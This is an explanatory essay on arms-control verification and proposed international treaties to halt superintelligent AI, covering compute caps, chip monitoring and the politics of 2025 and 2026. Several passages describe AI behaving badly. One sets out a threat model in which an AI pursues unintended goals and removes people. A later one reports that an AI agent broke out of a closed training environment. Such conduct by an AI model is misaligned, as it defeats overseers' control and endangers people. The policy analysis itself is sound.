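Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide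 waste and incompetence.

The INF case is encouraging because a better inspection method made an agreement possible between countries that still distrusted each other. One problem with all this evidence is that a government that does not want a treaty can use the difficulty of verification as an excuse, so internal documents such as the CIA report are more convincing than statements to the other side.

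Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors, more open societies and neutral inspectors could all ease the trade-off, though the CIA's use of UN teams shows how hard it is to keep inspectors neutral. They also defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Critics saw the omission as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have rejected inspections at its bases because they could have helped the United States choose targets. American and Israeli forces have since attacked inspected nuclear sites in Iran. The attacks will probably make other governments warier of inspectors, even if the attackers used nothing the inspectors had learned.

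### Twenty-four technologies and a "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe asked why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. They studied 24 technologies that countries have used as weapons or to carry weapons, mostly since the industrial revolution. To avoid missing successes, they checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

They left out components such as semiconductors, support systems such as railways, and manufacturing methods. Their theory predicts that arms control would fail for most of these, and governments had never seriously considered limiting them. Leaving them out was fair, because including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

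They rated each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one. It depends on physical features, how people develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and their visits are riskier when integration is high because they are likely to see many other important things.

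Some technologies changed over time and count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| Military and civilian forms | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | In both cases |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | In three cases, some with intrusive inspections |
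| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | In many cases, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" for arms control. The superpowers' discussions of a ban on anti-satellite weapons, held in three rounds between 1978 and 1989, show why. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

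Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because a system's military purpose may be visible only in its software and AI will be used almost everywhere. They suggest that governments limit how countries use such technologies instead of whether they possess them. Other countries could then respond only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe do not consider limits on the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, though chips are easier to find than software.

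The ratings need some caution. Vaynman and Volpe weighed several features of each technology and reduced them to "high" or "low" when they already knew how the negotiations had ended. They did check whether defining a technology differently would change its rating, but someone else might still rate a borderline case differently. The pattern also rests on so few cases that one more agreement in the dead zone would double that zone's success rate. The dead zone includes motor vehicles, which few governments have ever wanted to limit. The cases are not independent either, since the United States and the Soviet Union took part in many of them.

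The two studies also explain the missile agreement of 1972 differently. Vaynman and Volpe give less weight to satellites and more to a change in how the Soviet Union based its missiles. In the early 1960s it launched military and civilian rockets from similar pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case can't show which factor mattered more.

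The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case to interpret. Vaynman and Volpe think it supports their theory, because its members never solved the problem of verification. But the ban seems to have discouraged many countries from developing germ weapons. The dead zone may therefore be a better guide to where inspections will fail than to where bans are useless.

### Weapons that great powers did without

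Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that better inspections would be enough. They claim that major powers have never clearly given up a powerful weapon without a ready substitute. This claim has several apparent exceptions. On biological weapons, they quote British analysts who thought germs would add a "negligible" deterrent to the one the hydrogen bomb already provided. The Outer Space Treaty did not restrict development, and few people thought weapons in orbit would be effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well at the time, and the United States left it when such defences began to look practical.

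Many smaller countries have given up nuclear weapons or decided not to build them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries could rely on larger ones for protection, which a great power cannot do.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, is more hopeful in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog. He has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though many need further research. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, most of the world's attempts to build an atomic bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that armies used are easier to remember than those nobody built.

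Critics question the list's reasons. For example, Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but one reader thought poor batteries were a far more likely explanation. Another pointed out that many of the examples show one or two countries holding back, which may not have slowed the technology worldwide.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It counts a case as restraint only if someone passed up substantial value because of harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes projects dropped because they were too expensive or did not work. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering as one candidate, with an estimated value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

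None of these examples clearly refutes Emery-Xu and colleagues. Geoengineering is not mainly a weapon, radiological weapons were nearly useless to armies, and a country with ordinary hydrogen bombs did not need Teller's. Japan's rulers restricted guns for about 250 years, but they had ended the country's civil wars and faced no serious threat of invasion.

Still, the claim is hard to test fairly, because after a country gives up a weapon, historians can nearly always find a possible substitute or decide that the weapon was not very powerful. Maas warns against this kind of hindsight. The record is a good reason to expect great powers to resist such a ban, but it includes too few serious attempts at one to prove that they always will.

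### Four ways to govern a powerful technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues see four workable ways to govern the military use of a technology as important as advanced AI. One is a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons. This requires the least of great powers, because they don't have to open their own programmes to inspectors. It works best if the technology becomes less dangerous to develop over time, or if the states that have it stop wanting more of it, as happened with nuclear warheads.

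Another option is to limit development for everyone, with thorough monitoring by governments or an international body. A total ban would be the strictest version. Before agreeing, each great power would want to know how soon it would detect a violation, how soon the violator could have a working weapon, and whether anyone could stop the violator before then. It would also ask how safe it would be itself if the arrangement collapsed.

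Governments could instead give an international organisation a monopoly, as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic energy. To keep the organisation from abusing its power, they could put its equipment where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. This safeguard is cheap but risky, because one nervous government could end the arrangement by destroying the equipment.

Finally, one country or company might get so far ahead that nobody else could compete, and then make the rules itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues have more ethical concerns about this outcome than about the others, but they think it is fairly likely if nobody plans an alternative. They think it is too early to say which of the three deliberate arrangements is most practical for AI.

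### Why rivals sometimes agree

Inspections matter less for some agreements than the formal models suggest. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit is more feasible when it is clear, countries can check one another's compliance by some means, and few countries have to agree. Armed forces must also be able to follow it in practice. The rules on submarine warfare were clear, but a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship became an easy target.

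Scharre and Lamberth also argue that bans can work for weapons with some military use, because governments weigh a weapon's value against the suffering and instability it causes. Governments have sometimes accepted limits on such weapons. This view is less pessimistic than the argument about substitutes but consistent with it, since a useful weapon may still be replaceable.

Arms control may also depend on timing. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between countries. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure what it wants.

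A government that is, say, 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will probably not bother to negotiate. If a new leader or a political crisis reduces this to 50 per cent, an agreement with intrusive monitoring may be worth the risk. Uncertainty can also lead friendly countries that had relied on an informal understanding to want a written agreement, with light monitoring as a precaution.

The United States and the Soviet Union took the risk with the INF Treaty. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

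The theory gives diplomats a reason to have proposals ready before a crisis. It is less helpful for preserving an agreement, because a change of government can also bring in leaders who want to leave it. The United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran deal in 2018, after a new president took office.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics think that a determined opponent will cheat on any agreement it signs. Vaynman describes a school of thought which holds that countries always seek an advantage over their rivals, and that agreements mostly record what powerful countries already wanted. *Enemies in Agreement* does not try to settle that argument.

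Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Even a hostile government has no reason to cheat if its rival would notice at once and respond. But this assumes the rival acts on what it learns. Governments often disagree about the evidence or decide that a confrontation is not worth the trouble, as they did when Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles.

The later history of the INF Treaty supports both sides. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and after five years of complaints the United States left the treaty in 2019. Sceptics can fairly say that Russia built the missile despite the treaty. But the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991, and American intelligence did detect the new one. The violation also barely changed the balance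 of power, because Russia already had other ways to strike the same targets.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cooperation between rivals usually depends on the threat of punishing a violation later. That threat would be empty if one violation gave the cheat a weapon that could win a war quickly and so made it too strong to punish. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for decisive weapons that a country could build quickly and in secret, and much weaker for those that take years to build or that other weapons can deter.

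## Proposed international halts on superintelligent AI, 2023 to 2026

Superintelligent AI would be substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Nobody has built it, and some researchers want governments to ban it before anyone does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a halt and propose a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose founder and president together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

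Companies make AI models with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from those numbers or set those goals by hand. Scher and colleagues argue that a far more capable system made this way might pursue goals its makers never intended. It might get rid of people because they could build a rival to it, or harm them as a side effect of doing something else, and nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, they want to stop well short of it.

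Many experts reportedly put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, since there are no past cases to base them on.

If the argument is right, banning superintelligent AI only for harmful purposes would not work. The Biological Weapons Convention can let a vaccine company keep a germ because the company does not intend to release it, but a superintelligent system built to cure cancer could be as dangerous as one built for war. Two draft treaties therefore limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

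Opponents see AI as a general technology, more like electricity than a bomb. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points to faster scientific discovery, help finding treatments for diseases and better defence against cyber attacks. The company wants limits on superintelligence but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". People who oppose a ban would rather deal with harmful uses one by one than give up such benefits because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. The dispute is largely about whether developers could keep control of a superintelligent system, which nobody can safely test by building one.

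### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two computing thresholds. Countries would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any civilian or military AI system above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and security rules. The draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing they need.

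Because this ban covers possession, it would outlaw many models already in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

Under the draft, governments would report where they had large concentrations of advanced chips, and how many. It requires monitoring that can confirm what declared chips are doing and detect secret sites, but leaves the inspection rules and the agency that would enforce them to later negotiations. The draft does not restrict research on better algorithms. Governments would instead meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve.

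Each government would enforce the rules at home and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could each veto action there, a weakness the draft shares with the Biological Weapons Convention.

The planned agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

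Miotti drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The proposed ban on everything from development to use resembles the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The promise to negotiate in good faith against an arms race comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So does the right to withdraw, although Miotti would require six months' notice instead of three.

### MIRI's agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues specify much of what the earlier draft left open. Like that draft, their proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

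Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would first have to submit the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission, and an international technical body could make exceptions for uses like self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

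The draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Owners could keep their chips, but governments would update their lists of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

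The most unusual part is the limit on research. Countries would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. The proposal comes close to Bill Joy's call in 2000 to relinquish some knowledge, with an institution to decide which knowledge to give up.

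Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If these measures failed, members could escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it are open to debate, but might include several years of success in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI.

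Many of the mechanisms come from older treaties. The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the cameras would work much like those international inspectors use in nuclear plants. The restrictions on sales resemble export controls on nuclear equipment. Scher and colleagues also cite the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for stopping a new technology, but they consider its wording too weak because it does not prohibit making the weapon.

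The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes how they are approved. An executive council would have to approve each inspection, and its first members, the United States and China, would both have to agree. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of itself, whereas under the chemical treaty an accused country can block one only with the support of three-quarters of the council. The draft partly compensates for this by having the two countries monitor each other directly.

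The agreement would set the same limits for every country, including the leading ones, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to others. However, two governments would control the agreement's rules.

### Counting chips and reading software

Large computing clusters take up space and use a great deal of electricity, which makes them easier to find than smaller ones. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find ones a tenth of that size.

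Only a few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. The supply chain is much narrower than the chemical industry's, although China is building its own.

Software is harder to count because people can copy it at almost no cost, and a copy does not need a building or a power line of its own. Someone who finds one copy of a model learns little about how many others exist. A new algorithm may exist only as an idea that a few researchers understand.

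At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the chips with the official list, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work and check that the results matched. Inspectors would mainly need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, since the same chips can do both. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

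This partly answers Vaynman and Volpe, who expected AI to fall into their "dead zone" for arms control. Advanced AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips, but inspectors would still have to examine code and training data that might contain trade secrets or classified information. The draft would forbid them to take data away and would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring. These rules would ease the transparency-security trade-off, though a government might still worry about what a rival's inspectors could learn inside its data centres.

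Chips that can securely report their own activity would take an estimated two to five years to develop, so the draft initially relies on inspectors with physical access.

### When algorithms improve

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as researchers find ways to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If the factor were six instead, a fixed limit would allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the effective computation after three years. The table shows how many operations the original algorithms would have needed to match a model trained at a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

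| Years after the limit starts | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.16 × 10²⁶ |

At the sixfold rate, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years to keep it equally strict, which is less than half the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is their main reason for restricting research.

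The calculation may overstate the problem for a low limit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Progress measured on the largest models may therefore be faster than progress on models under the limit.

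On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

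A rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic treated that number as a starting point when it supported a California AI law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, which it expects would affect it more than most other developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold could burden smaller companies and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's figures suggest that some leading models need far fewer, but they do not show whether the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller companies.

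The two draft treaties set the limit at 10²⁴, a hundredth of 10²⁶, so it would still have stopped a model trained with nearly 10²⁶. But if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could match that model within the limit after about two and a half years. If it improved threefold a year, they would need a little over four.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. The writer feared that clusters too small to be monitored might soon be enough to build dangerous AI. Another user replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, so its most powerful ones may have used more.

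McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computing went into them. This makes sense for ordinary safety rules but would help less with a halt. A company can test a model only after training it, and the draft treaties are meant to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model.

### The politics of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control.

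Governments have not agreed to any such halt. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such measures may improve how companies develop AI, but they do not limit how capable it becomes.

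OpenAI proposed limits of that kind on 30 November. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. The company said the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

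OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke it.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the first stage of training and not reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Companies could also game the score easily. And limiting perplexity would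 encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Navies reacted similarly when a 1922 treaty limited battleships, by building more cruisers.

Anthropic has also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate their computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. This would make its promises easier to check, but the access would depend on Anthropic's permission and would not cover other companies.

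### Rivalry

A country that stopped alone would not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a halt must be global. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to race instead.

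Whether a halt would hold depends largely on what each government thinks the winner of a race would get. If the first country to build superintelligence could control it, that country might gain a decisive advantage, and others might be unable to punish it for cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider having a substitute a condition for great powers to give up a powerful weapon, and superintelligence would have no obvious substitute. But if nobody could control superintelligence, cheating would be suicidal, and rivals would have reason to stop without trusting each other. Governments that consider both outcomes possible might still race, particularly if they expected their rivals to. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

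Even an agreement made in good faith could break down quickly. MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, but a country that withdrew could use those chips to resume training. Baruch faced much the same problem with atomic plants that a government might seize. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but it would take away much of the AI that people already use.

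### Lost benefits

A halt would give up whatever benefits more capable general models might have brought. If such models would have sped up medical research, people would die, perhaps for decades, of diseases that doctors could otherwise have treated. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, as well as losses to industry and financial markets, because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

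The comparison depends heavily on whether the 10 per cent estimate is roughly right and how much of that risk a treaty would remove. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller could reasonably reject a treaty that meant decades of lost progress.

A shorter halt would have smaller drawbacks. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve alignment. Some researchers hope that AI could do much of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues reply that people would then have to rely on systems whose alignment was in doubt.

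A halt could also threaten civil liberties, since governments would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. That danger is serious, but the monitoring powers could still do harm, so a treaty would need separate limits on how governments could use them.

### The risk of war

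Enforcement is most dangerous when the violator is a great power. The United States and China are among the countries most able to build superintelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in either country could start a war worse than most of the disasters arms control treaties are meant to prevent.

Supporters of a halt answer that a credible threat might make an attack unnecessary. Scher and colleagues also think members could probably shut down a data centre without much damage to its surroundings. They want countries to gather their chips in known places partly because this would make them easier to disable.

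This could also make governments reluctant to join. A country that declared its data centres would be giving its rivals a list of targets, and American and Israeli forces have already attacked inspected nuclear sites in Iran. A false alarm could be as dangerous as a real violation. Governments went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and a secret AI project would be harder to confirm or rule out than a stock of germs. The draft includes a process for settling disputes before members take forceful action, but a government that believed a rival was weeks from building superintelligence might act before the process finished.
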